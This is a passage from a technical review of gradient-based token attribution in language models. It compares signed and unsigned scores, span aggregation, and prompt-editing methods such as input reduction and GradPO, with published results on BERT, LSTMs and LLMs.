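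The full results are more mixed than that example. On GPT-2, the contrast improved gradient × input for seven of the eleven kinds of sentence in the results and made it worse for four. In those four, the deciding word is almost always right next to the word being predicted. For "Phillip was lifting this mouse", where "this" rules out "mice", the figure fell from 0.984 to 0.507. An attribution that tends to highlight the preceding word will score very well on such sentences, so the drop isn't strong evidence against contrast. On GPT-Neo, a similar model, the contrast made gradient × input worse for eight of the eleven kinds, which is harder to discount.

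Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The students guessed correctly 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient × input and 65.6% with the contrastive version, a small benefit. Neither experiment shows whether masking the highlighted words changes the model's choice, which an editor needs to know.

More recent work applies the same idea to whole replies. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, describe a way to steer a language model towards preferred replies and away from dispreferred ones, such as a true answer and a common myth. Nguyen and colleagues published it at the ACL conference in 2026. Their target score is

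$$S(x) = \log P(y_{\text{pos}} \mid x) - \log P(y_{\text{neg}} \mid x),$$

where $y_{\text{pos}}$ is the preferred reply and $y_{\text{neg}}$ the dispreferred one. They attribute this score to the input tokens with integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference to the input, here in five steps. They then keep two groups of tokens for each text: the three that most favour the preferred reply, and the three that most favour the other one.

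The method masks each group in turn, records how the model's internal state changes, and combines the changes from 50 examples into a vector for each layer. Adding these vectors to the internal states steers later replies without editing the user's text.

For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 34.15% to 47.37%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, hardly changed (from 69.27% to 69.15%). For LLaVA-1.6-7B, which also takes images, the rate of made-up content fell from 0.624 to 0.514.

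Nguyen and colleagues also tested how much parts of the method contributed. Llama scored 38.47% on TruthfulQA when they picked the tokens at random, 41.68% when they used ordinary gradients, and 45.29% when they used integrated gradients of a single reply's log-probability. The contrast therefore accounts for about two of the thirteen points gained, and averaging gradients along the path seems to matter more.

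Masking the tokens with the most negative scores substantially raised the model's preference for the good reply, and masking those with the most positive scores lowered it.

### Scoring a whole reply

For a whole reply, the usual target score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) writes as

$$S(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

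Computing the gradient of a reply's log-probability takes one forward pass and one backward pass, once the model has generated a reply or the user has supplied one. The forward pass runs on the prompt and reply together and gives the log-probability of every token in the reply. The backward pass gives the gradient of the sum of these log-probabilities with respect to the prompt. The reply doesn't have to be the one the model would give. *ABLE* scores every option of a multiple-choice question this way and gets a separate attribution for each.

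The wording of the reply stays fixed, so the score may drop sharply even if masking a phrase would only lead the model to make the same point in different words. An editor who wants to remove a piece of advice from a reply should therefore read what the model writes after the edit, as well as check that the old reply has become less likely.

Longer replies usually have lower total log-probabilities because every token adds a negative number. A common remedy is to divide the total by the number of tokens, as *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) does in its loss. For a single reply, this divides every attribution by the same number, so their ranking does not change. However, it can substantially change a contrast between replies of different lengths.

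Suppose a model could answer a request with an 8-token refusal or an 80-token answer. Masking a phrase lowers the log-probability of each token in the refusal by 0.1 and of each token in the answer by 0.02. The summed log-probabilities fall by 0.8 and 1.6, so the refusal gains 0.8 relative to the answer. If we average over tokens instead, the refusal loses 0.08 relative to the answer. The sum is the right score for comparing the probabilities of these two exact replies. The average is more useful for comparing how well each reply fits the prompt per token, without letting the longer one dominate.

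Adding up the reply's log-probabilities before differentiating requires only one backward pass, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. But the result doesn't show which part of the reply a phrase affected. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) instead treats each new token as a separate classification, with its own attribution over the prompt and everything written so far. With gradients, a 200-token reply needs 200 backward passes. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which adds second derivatives, also computes scores for each output token and combines them, and the computation it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of output tokens.

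In *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) object to contrastive gradients partly because of this extra computation. Their task was to find the passage that supports each part of an answer. On one dataset, contrastive gradients found the right passage 71.3% of the time with one model and 72.2% with another. A method based on attention weights and sentence structure beat GPT-4's 90.6% without any backward passes. Human annotators decided which passage was right, so the comparison measures how well each method finds supporting evidence, not how well it predicts the effect of removing a passage.

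Averaging over many examples can cause a similar problem because opposite effects cancel. Suppose a developer uses the same instructions with a thousand different user messages, and masking one sentence of the instructions is predicted to raise the target score by 0.8 for half of the messages and lower it by 0.8 for the rest. The average predicted change is zero, which is the correct estimate if the developer wants to change the average score. But a developer who uses that average to find sentences that affect individual replies will miss one of the most influential sentences.

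To deal with cancellation when combining the changes from their 50 examples, Nguyen and colleagues used the first principal component, the direction along which the changes vary most. Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.85% on TruthfulQA with this method, compared with 56.17% with the mean. The first principal component works for building a steering vector, but a developer choosing sentences to edit still needs to know which replies each sentence affects. The simplest way to find out is to keep the scores for each message separate, as *ABLE* does with its samples, and average them only once the purpose is clear.

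## Ranking tokens by magnitude or by sign

The backward pass gives each token a gradient with thousands of entries, which must be reduced to one number to rank the tokens. One option is the gradient's length, which has no sign. Another is the signed dot product of the gradient with a particular change in the token's embedding, such as the change to the mask embedding. These two methods can rank the same tokens very differently.

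### What each score measures

Papers use two kinds of length. If $g_{t,k}$ is entry $k$ of the gradient at token $t$, the L2 norm and the L1 norm are

$$\lVert g_t \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k g_{t,k}^2}, \qquad \lVert g_t \rVert_1 = \sum_k |g_{t,k}|.$$

The L2 norm of a token's gradient is its ordinary geometric length. It equals the largest first-order change in the target score from shifting the token's embedding a distance of 1, which happens when the shift is along the gradient. The L1 norm is the largest first-order change when each entry of the embedding can move by up to 1 independently. In the film-review example, the gradient for "the" is (1, −1). The best shift of length 1 is about (0.71, −0.71), which raises the score by 1.41. If each entry can move by up to 1, the best shift is (1, −1), which raises the score by 2.

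Shifting a token's embedding along or against the gradient usually doesn't produce the embedding of an actual word. So a large gradient norm means that some change to the embedding would have a strong effect, but it doesn't identify an edit that would produce that change.

The predicted masking effect describes one particular edit. It is related to the L2 norm by

$$g_t \cdot (r - e_t) = \lVert g_t \rVert_2 \,\lVert r - e_t \rVert_2 \cos\theta_t,$$

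where $\theta_t$ is the angle between the gradient and the move to the reference. The norm keeps the first factor and ignores the distance and the angle. In thousands of dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to each other. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, positive or negative. Tokens with equal norms can therefore have predicted effects that differ many times over and have opposite signs.

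Taking the absolute value of the predicted effect removes its sign but still describes the same edit. One can also keep only the positive scores and set the negative ones to zero, or do the reverse. Nguyen and colleagues similarly separated the tokens favouring a good reply from those favouring a bad one.

For the three-token example, the scores are:

| Token | L1 norm | L2 norm | Predicted masking effect | Absolute value |
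|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.7 | 0.54 | −0.85 | 0.85 |
| the | 2.0 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| dull | 0.7 | 0.50 | +0.75 | 0.75 |

Both norms rank "the" first, although the estimated effect of masking it is zero. This ranking still makes sense because replacing "the" with "superb" or "dull" is predicted to change the score by one unit. Ranking by the absolute value of the masking estimate puts "superb" and "dull" close together, although masking them should move the score in opposite directions.

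Some papers average the entries for each token, and the meaning of this "mean" depends on what they average:

- The mean of the gradient's absolute values is the L1 norm divided by the number of dimensions, so it ranks tokens exactly as the L1 norm does.
- The mean of the gradient's raw entries lets positive and negative entries cancel. It estimates the effect of adding the same small amount to every entry of the embedding, which doesn't correspond to any obvious edit.
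- The mean of the entry-by-entry products of gradient and embedding is gradient × input divided by the number of dimensions, so it gives the same ranking as gradient × input.

### Which score suits which edit

Masking should start with the most negative predicted effects if the goal is to lower a score, or the most positive if the goal is to raise it. Suppose the dentist's office uses the "spam" logit minus the "personal" logit as its score, and the predicted effects are −1.2 for masking "act now", −0.8 for "free whitening" and +1.5 for "your appointment on Tuesday". Ranking by absolute value would put the appointment first, but masking it would probably make the email look more like spam. To lower the score, the office should edit "act now", then "free whitening", and leave the appointment alone even if it had planned to change three phrases.

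Someone who wants to shorten a prompt without changing the reply needs tokens with effects near zero. These are in the middle of a signed ranking, because the tokens with strong effects are at both ends. A small gradient norm is further evidence that a token is safe to remove. The size of the predicted effect can't exceed the norm times the distance to the reference, so a small norm guarantees a small estimate for any reference at a moderate distance. The token "the" would fail this stricter test, even though its predicted masking effect is zero.

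The norm is most useful for finding places to rewrite before the new text is known, because the dot product requires that text as a reference. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) handles this case by masking the tokens with the largest L1 norms and using a second model to fill the gaps with text meant to change a classifier's label.

They also tried masking tokens at random. On film reviews, both versions changed the label every time, but the edits averaged 17.3% of the review's length with the norm and 25.7% with random masking. On multiple-choice reading questions, the norm changed the answer 91.5% of the time, against 79.9% for random masking, and again made smaller edits. The norm is therefore better than chance at choosing places to edit, but these results don't show how a signed score would compare.

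If a list of candidate words is available, HotFlip's calculation is more specific than the gradient norm. It estimates the effect of each replacement separately, so a token can't rank highly just because its gradient is large in a direction where no candidate lies.

### Early tests on text classifiers

Studies from 2020 and 2021 found that, on BERT, signed estimates were often much worse than unsigned scores at finding tokens whose removal lowers a score. Accurate signed estimates should be the best way to find such tokens.

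Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared scores on three types of network: BERT, a convolutional network, and an LSTM, which is a recurrent network. The tasks were to judge the logical relation between two sentences and to classify the sentiment of film reviews and tweets. For each score, they masked the top 10% of tokens, then the top 20%, and so on up to 100%, and measured the area under the resulting performance curve. A lower area means that the classifier lost accuracy sooner. Their averages for five trained copies of BERT were:

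| Order of masking | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.05 | 49.26 | 56.45 |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 38.01 | 49.05 | 39.29 |
| L2 norm of the entry-by-entry products | 37.05 | 50.22 | 37.04 |
| Mean of the entry-by-entry products | 56.98 | 64.47 | 55.52 |
| Real effect of setting a token to zero | 55.24 | 69.00 | 52.23 |

The third and fourth rows start from the same products of gradient and embedding, but taking their L2 norm gives much better results than taking their mean. A likely reason is that positive and negative products can cancel in the mean, which also keeps the sign of the result, while the L2 norm ignores signs. Atanasova and colleagues suggest instead that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens. But the mean is signed gradient × input divided by the same number for every token, and that division can't change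 the tokens' order.

For the gradient itself, the mean did about as well as the L2 norm (37.98 against 38.01 on the sentence pairs). This makes sense if the code took absolute values before averaging, because the mean would then rank tokens in the same order as the L1 norm.

The ranking in the last row of the table comes from setting each token to zero and rerunning the model, so it doesn't rely on a linear approximation. It was still close to random on sentence pairs and worse than random on film reviews, so curvature can't fully explain the poor performance of signed gradient × input. Two differences between the ranking and the test may also have contributed. The ranking was based on the effect of setting one token at a time to zero, while the test replaced many tokens at once with mask tokens.

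No score reliably identified important words in the film reviews, which averaged 835 tokens. Ranking tokens by the gradient's L2 norm was only 0.2 points better than random masking, and results varied by about nine points between trained copies of BERT.

It is hard to judge a ranking when nobody knows which words the model uses. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted invented tokens such as "#0" and "#1" into some of the training texts and set the labels to match, so that they knew which words mattered. In the simplest version, the presence of one token decided the label. In harder versions, the label depended on whether two tokens were both present, or on their order.

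To check that the models had learned these rules, Bastings and colleagues tested them on texts that all contained planted tokens, and accuracy was at least 99.7%. Models trained on the original data got 50% on the same texts, no better than guessing. The researchers then measured precision, the share of the top one or two places in a ranking occupied by planted tokens.

For BERT, the L1 and L2 norms had a precision of at least 0.87 in all nine combinations of dataset and rule, and at least 0.99 in seven of them. Precision was much lower for signed gradient × input (0.29 to 0.59) and for the mean of the gradient's raw entries (0.34 to 0.46).

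For an LSTM, the order was mostly reversed. Gradient × input beat the L2 norm in seven of the nine combinations and tied it in one. When a single token decided whether a comment was toxic, gradient × input always ranked that token first, while the L2 norm did so 37% of the time. Each result came from one trained model, so small differences mean little, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

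In *An Investigation of Language Model Interpretability via Sentence Editing*, Stevens and Su (2020) compared gradient × input with its absolute value. They trained classifiers to decide whether a sentence from a scientific paper needed editing. Professional editors had corrected the sentences, so Stevens and Su could check whether the words the editors changed ranked highly. They used 1,321 spelling corrections and 6,741 edits that only deleted text.

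For spelling errors, ranking tokens by the absolute value of the attribution score gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.701 with BERT, compared with 0.407 for the signed score. With RoBERTa, which has the same design but more training, the values were 0.675 and 0.310. Deleted text was harder to find, but the absolute value still did better with RoBERTa (0.321 against 0.168). Attention weights did better than both scores on both kinds of edit.

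This study measures agreement with editors, and a classifier may rely on different words. A misspelling should still raise the score for "needs editing", so a negative sign on a misspelt word is wrong. Among the sentences that BERT correctly marked as needing a spelling correction, the word the editors corrected ranked first in 61.5% by absolute value and in 32.2% by signed score. A word with the largest absolute value and a positive sign would rank first in both, so in at least 29.3% of the sentences, the misspelt word had the largest absolute value but a negative sign. That is almost half of the cases in which it had the largest absolute value, about what random signs would produce.

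### Why the verdicts differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what counts as success. Annotators and planted rules identify words that matter, which can include words that are evidence against the predicted label. For example, under the rule that "#0" before "#1" means label 0, a classifier might treat "#1" as evidence for label 1 but still predict label 0 because of the order. A correct signed score would then put "#1" at the bottom of the ranking, and the test would count that as a failure. This can't explain the poor results with one planted token, because that token always supports the predicted label.

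Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry information around each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy than an LSTM's. This could explain why the norm works better for BERT, but not why gradient × input works so badly with BERT.

The zero reference may be the cause. BERT adds the vectors for a word and its position, then normalises the sum to a standard scale before the first layer. If the sum only got shorter, normalisation would undo the change, so the output would stay the same and the slope towards zero would be almost flat, however important the word was. Shrinking only the word's own vector does change the normalised result, because the position vector stays the same size. A standard LSTM doesn't have this normalisation step. These studies didn't test this explanation, but one of Bastings and colleagues' results fits it. Averaging gradients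 over 100 or 1,000 steps from a zero reference gave BERT the same precision as gradient × input in all nine combinations. Using the mask embedding as the reference, with logits as the target scores, improved precision in seven of them.

The difference between LSTMs and BERT isn't enough to explain why the two studies disagree. In the masking test by Atanasova and colleagues, the L2 norm of the products beat their mean on all three tasks for the LSTM too. The studies used different tasks and definitions of success, and I don't see a way to reconcile them fully from the published figures.

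Sign is valuable when it is right. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, showed this with versions of RoBERTa that they had trained on heavily masked text, so that mask tokens were familiar. They masked the top-ranked tokens in stages, recomputed the scores after each stage, and compared the loss of performance with that from random masking. On short film reviews, the results were as follows, where higher is better and a negative figure is worse than random:

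| Score | With sign | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | −3.7 | 7.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 51.6 | 16.6 |

The L2 norm of the gradient scored 12.2 and the L1 norm 12.1. Keeping the sign tripled the result for leave-one-out but made gradient × input worse than random. The L2 norm averaged higher than signed gradient × input on all 16 datasets, though the difference was negligible on one.

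Leave-one-out had an advantage because it used the same mask for the ranking and the test. Signed scores can also push a classifier all the way to the opposite label, which unsigned scores aren't designed to do. Madsen and colleagues leave readers to decide whether the comparison is fair. It is fair for an editor who wants to lower a score, because the goal is to push the classifier towards the other label.

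The cosine formula helps explain why the sign is so easy to get wrong. Suppose the gradient's norm and the distance to the mask are both 1, and the cosine is −0.05. The predicted effect of masking is then −0.05. If the slope rises steadily by 0.2 on the way to the mask, the actual effect is −0.05 + 0.2/2 = +0.05. This modest curvature reverses the sign, but the norm still correctly shows that the model is sensitive to the token.

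The sign is certain to be right only if the predicted effect is larger in magnitude than the maximum possible error, so predictions close to zero are the least reliable for direction. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* adds a lower limit on the error, which also grows with the square of the distance when the log-likelihood's curvature is consistent along the path.

### Signed scores on large language models

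Results for BERT may not carry over to current language models. Llama, for example, normalises a copy of each token's vector inside every layer and adds the layer's output to the original vector. Shortening an embedding therefore makes it smaller relative to what the layers add, even if the first normalisation removes the difference in length. The slope towards a zero embedding needn't be as flat as it may be in BERT.

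Signed gradient × input is still used on these models. *ABLE* uses it partly because its simple form allows a mathematical analysis of how stable the scores are. That is a sensible reason for a method that compares whole models by their attribution patterns, but an editor needs the sign of a phrase's score to match the direction of the effect of removing that phrase.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested input × gradient on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by masking tokens in factual prompts, reading-comprehension questions and film reviews. Input × gradient and the other existing methods did much worse on the reviews, where many words convey the sentiment, than on the other tasks. The paper's own method, which passes a target for the answer backwards through the layers, still did much better than they did on the reviews. The drop resembles the one Atanasova and colleagues found with BERT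 on long reviews, but it doesn't show whether a norm would have done better.

Comparisons between norms and signed scores also need to control how much text remains. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* warns that a method can get a better faithfulness score simply because the altered input contains more information. This could easily happen if a test hides tokens in proportion to their scores, because a norm is almost never zero, while keeping only the positive part of a signed score gives many tokens a score of zero. Masking the same number of tokens under each ranking avoids the problem.

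Anyone with access to the model can check the signs directly. For the dentist's email, the office could mask 20 tokens from different parts of the ranking, one at a time, and count how often the score moves in the predicted direction. If the signs are right only about half the time, the office should use the norm to make a shortlist and mask each candidate to find out whether it raises or lowers the score.

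## Turning token scores into spans

An editor usually changes a phrase or a sentence rather than a single token. Turning token scores into edits therefore requires deciding where each span begins and ends, combining the scores inside it, and choosing which spans to edit together.

### Where a span begins and ends

It makes sense to start by joining the pieces of each word, even if the plan is to edit single words. A tokenizer might split "whitening" into "whit" and "ening", and masking only one of them leaves a fragment that may never have appeared in the model's training data.

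A simple way to get phrases is to take the highest-scoring tokens, such as the top 10%, and merge adjacent ones. MiCE also selects tokens by percentage, but varies the percentage from text to text. For the dentist's 200-token email, 10% is 20 tokens, which could form two long phrases or 20 isolated words, so this method doesn't control the number of spans. It can also split a phrase. If "free" and "whitening" make the top 10% but "teeth" doesn't, "free teeth whitening" becomes two spans. Merging across gaps of one or two tokens fixes this, but the editor then changes some tokens with low scores.

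Fixed windows, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues use for prompts, give every span the same length, so long spans have no advantage. But their boundaries don't depend on the text and may fall in the middle of a phrase. Sliding a ten-token window along the email one token at a time avoids this. It gives 191 windows, and scoring them all takes very little computation, because each sum can be found from the previous one by adding one token's score and subtracting another's. The top five windows may all cover the same phrase, so a program has to discard any window that overlaps a higher-scoring one.

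Sentences and instructions are easier to read and rewrite than single tokens. Sequence Salience, the prompt-debugging tool from Tenney and colleagues, lets a user switch between tokens, words, sentences, lines, paragraphs and custom units defined by a search pattern. When the user selects part of a model's reply, the tool colours the earlier text by its score. The best unit depends on the problem. For the restaurant prompt, the developer looked at sentences. In another example, where a model got a maths problem wrong, the developer looked at words to see which numbers mattered. After the developer removed some calculation notes from the prompt, the scores concentrated on the right numbers, but the model still got the answer wrong.

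Long chains of reasoning have few obvious instructions to use as units. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) splits them at blank lines, which reasoning models tend to write between steps. If this gives more than 100 steps, it merges neighbouring ones, so 250 steps become 100 units of two or three steps each. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (Wang, Liu and Ren, 2026) instead splits where the model starts a new paragraph with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively".

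A span can also grow outward from a high-scoring token. Suppose five neighbouring tokens have gradient norms of 0.2, 0.7, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, and the threshold is 60% of the peak. The span starts at the third token and takes in the second and fourth. The span's length therefore depends on the scores, but one low-scoring word in the middle of a phrase stops the growth.

### Sums, means and maxima

Three phrases from the email show how much the choice of span score matters. The target score is again the "spam" logit minus the "personal" logit, and the tokenizer splits "whitening" in two:

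| Phrase | Predicted masking effects of its tokens | Sum | Mean | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "act now" | −0.6, −0.6 | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| "free whitening" | −0.9, +0.1, 0 | −0.8 | −0.27 | −0.9 |
| "we look forward to seeing you at our new practice" | −0.15 for each of ten tokens | −1.5 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The sum ranks the long phrase first, the mean ranks "act now" first, and the largest drop (the maximum with the sign reversed) ranks "free whitening" first.

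Only the sum estimates the effect of masking the whole phrase, because the linear formula adds up the effects of the tokens. The sum favours long spans because many small effects can outweigh one large one. It also adds up small errors, so if the estimates for all ten tokens in the long phrase are wrong by 0.1 in the same direction, the total is wrong by 1.0.

The mean is the predicted drop per token, which is useful to someone who wants to change as few words as possible. But a single influential word has little effect on the mean of a long span. If "free" were in a 20-token sentence whose other tokens all had scores of zero, the sentence's mean would be only −0.045. The maximum would give that sentence a high rank, but it reflects only one token in each span. A span of ten tokens with effects of −0.6 each would rank the same as "act now", although the predicted effect of masking it is five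 times as large.

A compromise is to charge a price $\lambda$ for every token edited and look for the span $A$ with the lowest value of

$$\hat{\Delta}_A + \lambda\,|A|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of tokens in the span. With a price of zero, this is the sum. At any price above about 0.04, "act now" beats the long phrase. The price has to come from the editor, since nothing in the model determines how much an extra changed word matters.

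Positive and negative scores can also cancel when summed. In the film-review example, a span containing both "superb" and "dull" gets −0.85 + 0.75 = −0.10. This is the correct linear estimate for masking both words together. But an editor who ranks spans by their sums would skip this span, which contains the two words with the strongest predicted effects.

Wang and colleagues use a ratio that reveals such cancellation. If $a_t$ is the score of token $t$, it is

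$$\frac{\left|\sum_{t \in A} a_t\right|}{\sum_{t \in A} |a_t|}.$$

The ratio is 1 if all the scores have the same sign, and about 0.06 for "superb" and "dull". An editor could split any span that has strong token scores but a low ratio. Wang and colleagues instead used the ratio to choose which parts of a model's written reasoning to train on. They selected segments with large integrated gradients scores and a ratio of at most 0.8, because they regard mixed signs as evidence of reflective reasoning.

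To measure a segment's strength, Wang and colleagues add the absolute values of its scores and divide by the square root of its length. This only partly removes the advantage of long segments. A segment four times as long as another with the same average absolute score still has twice the strength. With one of their settings, the selected segments made up about 33% of all segments but 45% of the tokens, so they were on average about 1.7 times as long as the rest. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the many unselected segments that repeat earlier text or break off early, but the formula probably contributes as well.

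Gradient norms are never negative, so they can't cancel, but their sum grows as a span gets longer. Sequence Salience sums both kinds of score, and Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that this may make long segments look more important. They report anecdotally that punctuation and short function words didn't get high scores in their examples, and that the important segments were still easy to spot.

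Yang, Alrabah and colleagues (2026), in *GBC*, compared means and maxima directly. They studied systems in which several copies of a language model pass text to each other. To trace an error, their method scores the whole output of each earlier model by the mean or maximum of its token scores and follows the highest-scoring output. GPT-4 then uses the resulting trail to rewrite the models' prompts. The table gives the percentage of dialogue turns in which the system recorded all of a customer's wishes correctly, and its overall score on customer-service tasks for a shop:

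| Span score | Qwen-3-32B, dialogues | Llama-3.3-70B, dialogues | Qwen-3-32B, shop | Llama-3.3-70B, shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rewriting | 28.9 | 24.3 | 13.0 | 6.1 |
| Mean L1 norm | 54.4 | 28.6 | 13.9 | 8.7 |
| Maximum L1 norm | 53.0 | 36.7 | 24.3 | 9.6 |
| Mean gradient × input | 51.9 | 39.0 | 24.3 | 8.7 |
| Maximum gradient × input | 51.0 | 38.9 | 17.4 | 9.6 |

The maximum did better than the mean in three of the four columns for the L1 norm, while the mean did better in three for gradient × input. Many of the gaps are small, and the results also depend on how GPT-4 used the trail. On the dialogues, the L1 norm traced errors to the right part of the system more often than gradient × input did, with both models. Yet Llama's worst result after rewriting came from the mean L1 norm, so more accurate tracing didn't reliably lead to better prompts.

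With large units, the choice of token score may matter less. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) looks for a small core of reasoning steps that is enough to reach the answer. Plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients produced cores of similar size, all smaller than those from a random method.

Errors in token scores carry over into their sums. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model on both the original text and a version with all the tokens under study masked. Its backward pass uses average slopes between the two runs instead of slopes at the original text. The resulting token scores add up exactly to the measured change in the model's output between the runs, so summing them by sentence preserves the total. However, a sentence's share of that total isn't the effect of masking that sentence alone, because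 the total comes from masking all the sentences at once.

### Choosing several spans together

If the candidate spans don't overlap, the best set of three under the linear estimate is the three with the best individual scores. A real model may combine their effects differently.

Suppose the filter adds 1.5 to the email's score only if the text mentions both a free offer and a credit card. Masking either phrase or both lowers the score by 1.5. If masking "act now" lowers it by 1.0, masking the two highest-ranked phrases lowers the score by only 1.5, while masking one of them and "act now" lowers it by 2.5. Redundant phrases cause the opposite problem, because masking one may barely change the score while the other remains.

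In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) deleted words from short film reviews, starting with the highest-ranked, and averaged the drop in a RoBERTa classifier's predicted probability over all stages of deletion. The average drop was 0.218 for a random order, 0.327 for a ranking by gradient norm and 0.509 for a ranking by the real effect of deleting each word alone. A beam search that measured the effects of deleting words together reached 0.740.

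The beam search was bound to do well because it optimised a combination of this measure and a related one. The result for single deletions is more informative because their effects were measured directly rather than estimated linearly, so the shortfall of 0.23 comes from ranking the words separately.

Recomputing the gradient after each edit solves part of the problem. Once the office has masked the free offer, the credit card no longer affects the score, and a new gradient can put "act now" first. If two phrases are redundant, the new gradient can also reveal one after the other is masked. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) uses this in a test that masks the top-ranked tokens in rounds, retraining the model and recomputing the ranking each time. The test may still miss some redundant tokens unless it masks one token per round, which would require too much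 retraining.

An editor doesn't retrain the model, so much less computation is needed. Choosing three of the email's 20 phrases from a single gradient takes about as much computation as two forward passes, and recomputing the gradient before each choice takes about as much as six. Masking every remaining phrase at each step would take 57 passes, and trying every set of three would take 1,140, plus one pass for the unaltered text in each case. But recomputing the gradient still means choosing one span at a time, so if two redundant phrases both score near zero, the editor may never choose either. The edits must also be made in sequence, and each new gradient is computed on a text further from the original.

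### Removing the least important words

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) showed how far such a sequence of edits can drift. Its procedure, input reduction, scored each word by gradient × input, with the predicted label's probability as the target. It then removed the lowest-scoring word, recomputed the scores and repeated these steps while the model's prediction stayed the same. A beam search helped find the shortest possible result.

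For a model that answered questions about a paragraph, input reduction cut "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The shortened questions averaged 2.27 words. The averages were 1.50 words for judging the relation between two sentences and 2.30 for answering questions about images.

People couldn't do the same on the reading questions, where shortening the question lowered their score for matching the correct answer from 80.58 to 31.72. When they compared a shortened question with one of the same length made by removing random words, they preferred the first only 53.7% of the time.

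Feng and colleagues attribute these results mainly to overconfidence, because training never taught the models to be unsure about meaningless text. They report that the gradient picked the same words as removing each word and rerunning the model, so the linear estimate probably didn't cause the results. But the scoring rule may have helped keep confidence high. Input reduction removed the word with the lowest signed score, which is the word whose removal should raise the probability most, or lower it least. It therefore removed evidence against the prediction before words that hardly mattered.

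The importance of the remaining words also changed abruptly. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, removing a single unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. A ranking from the original text would not have shown this change.

The models tested were mostly recurrent networks, and current language models may behave differently. The experiment still matters for automatic prompt shortening, because a program that checks only whether the output stays the same can keep deleting words until the prompt is unreadable.

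### Growing and rewriting spans with GradPO

*Two-Stage Prompt Optimization for Few-Shot Relation Extraction* (Chakma, Surdeanu and Blanco, 2026) presents GradPO, which combines span growth with a search over replacements. GradPO is meant to improve the instructions given to a model that identifies relations, such as the one between a person and an employer. The model sees one example of a relation, then answers "yes" or "no" to whether another sentence expresses that relation between two marked names.

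Another program first rewrites the whole prompt. GradPO then refines the result in rounds, and each round goes as follows:

1. It takes a sample of training examples with equal numbers of correct "yes", correct "no", wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers. Without this balance, "no" would dominate, because most of the sentences express none of the candidate relations.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss for every token in the prompt.
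3. Starting from the strongest peaks, it extends each span left and right while the neighbouring gradients stay above a threshold. It never edits "yes", "no" or certain terms that the rest of the input uses.
4. It ranks the spans by their largest gradient magnitude and keeps the top five for Qwen3-4B or the top three for Gemma3-4B.
5. The model that will use the prompt proposes five replacements for each span and may keep the original wording.
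6. A beam search goes through the spans in turn, tries every replacement in each of the best prompts so far, and keeps the five with the lowest combined score. This score adds a penalty for unnatural text to the loss.
7. It tests those five prompts on separate validation data, and the best one becomes the starting point for the next round.

A span grown from a peak has that peak as its maximum score. Ranking spans by their maximum is therefore the same as ranking the peaks, so long spans gain no advantage from their length. The growth step only sets how much text around each peak to rewrite. The unsigned magnitude also suits this task because GradPO chooses the spans before the replacements exist.

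The main comparison was with GreaTer, a method that uses gradients to edit one token at a time. Chakma and colleagues also tested LPO, which uses no gradients and asks a language model to mark the phrases that need editing. Of 19 prompts from the first stage, GradPO improved 14, while GreaTer and LPO improved eight each. These are some of the F1 scores, which combine the share of reported relations that are correct with the share of real relations found:

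| Model, dataset and first stage | Before | GreaTer | LPO | GradPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FS-TACRED, 5 rounds | 26.5 | 25.9 | 24.8 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, FS-TACRED, 10 rounds | 28.3 | 28.8 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| Gemma3-4B, FS-FewRel, 5 rounds | 30.3 | 30.2 | 37.5 | 32.7 |

GradPO improved prompts more consistently than the other methods, but LPO sometimes improved them much more. Chakma and colleagues present 29.0 as a new record for FS-TACRED, yet LPO reached 31.9 in their own experiments.

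The results also don't show how much the spans contributed. GradPO differs from GreaTer in editing several places per round, using replacements from a language model and trying more candidates. In the largest setting, it tested 105 prompts per round on the training sample, compared with 25 for GreaTer. A version of GreaTer that edited the token with the largest gradient reached 27.2 in the first row of the table, so choosing the position by gradient may account for some of the gain. Running GradPO with randomly chosen spans would have tested this more directly.

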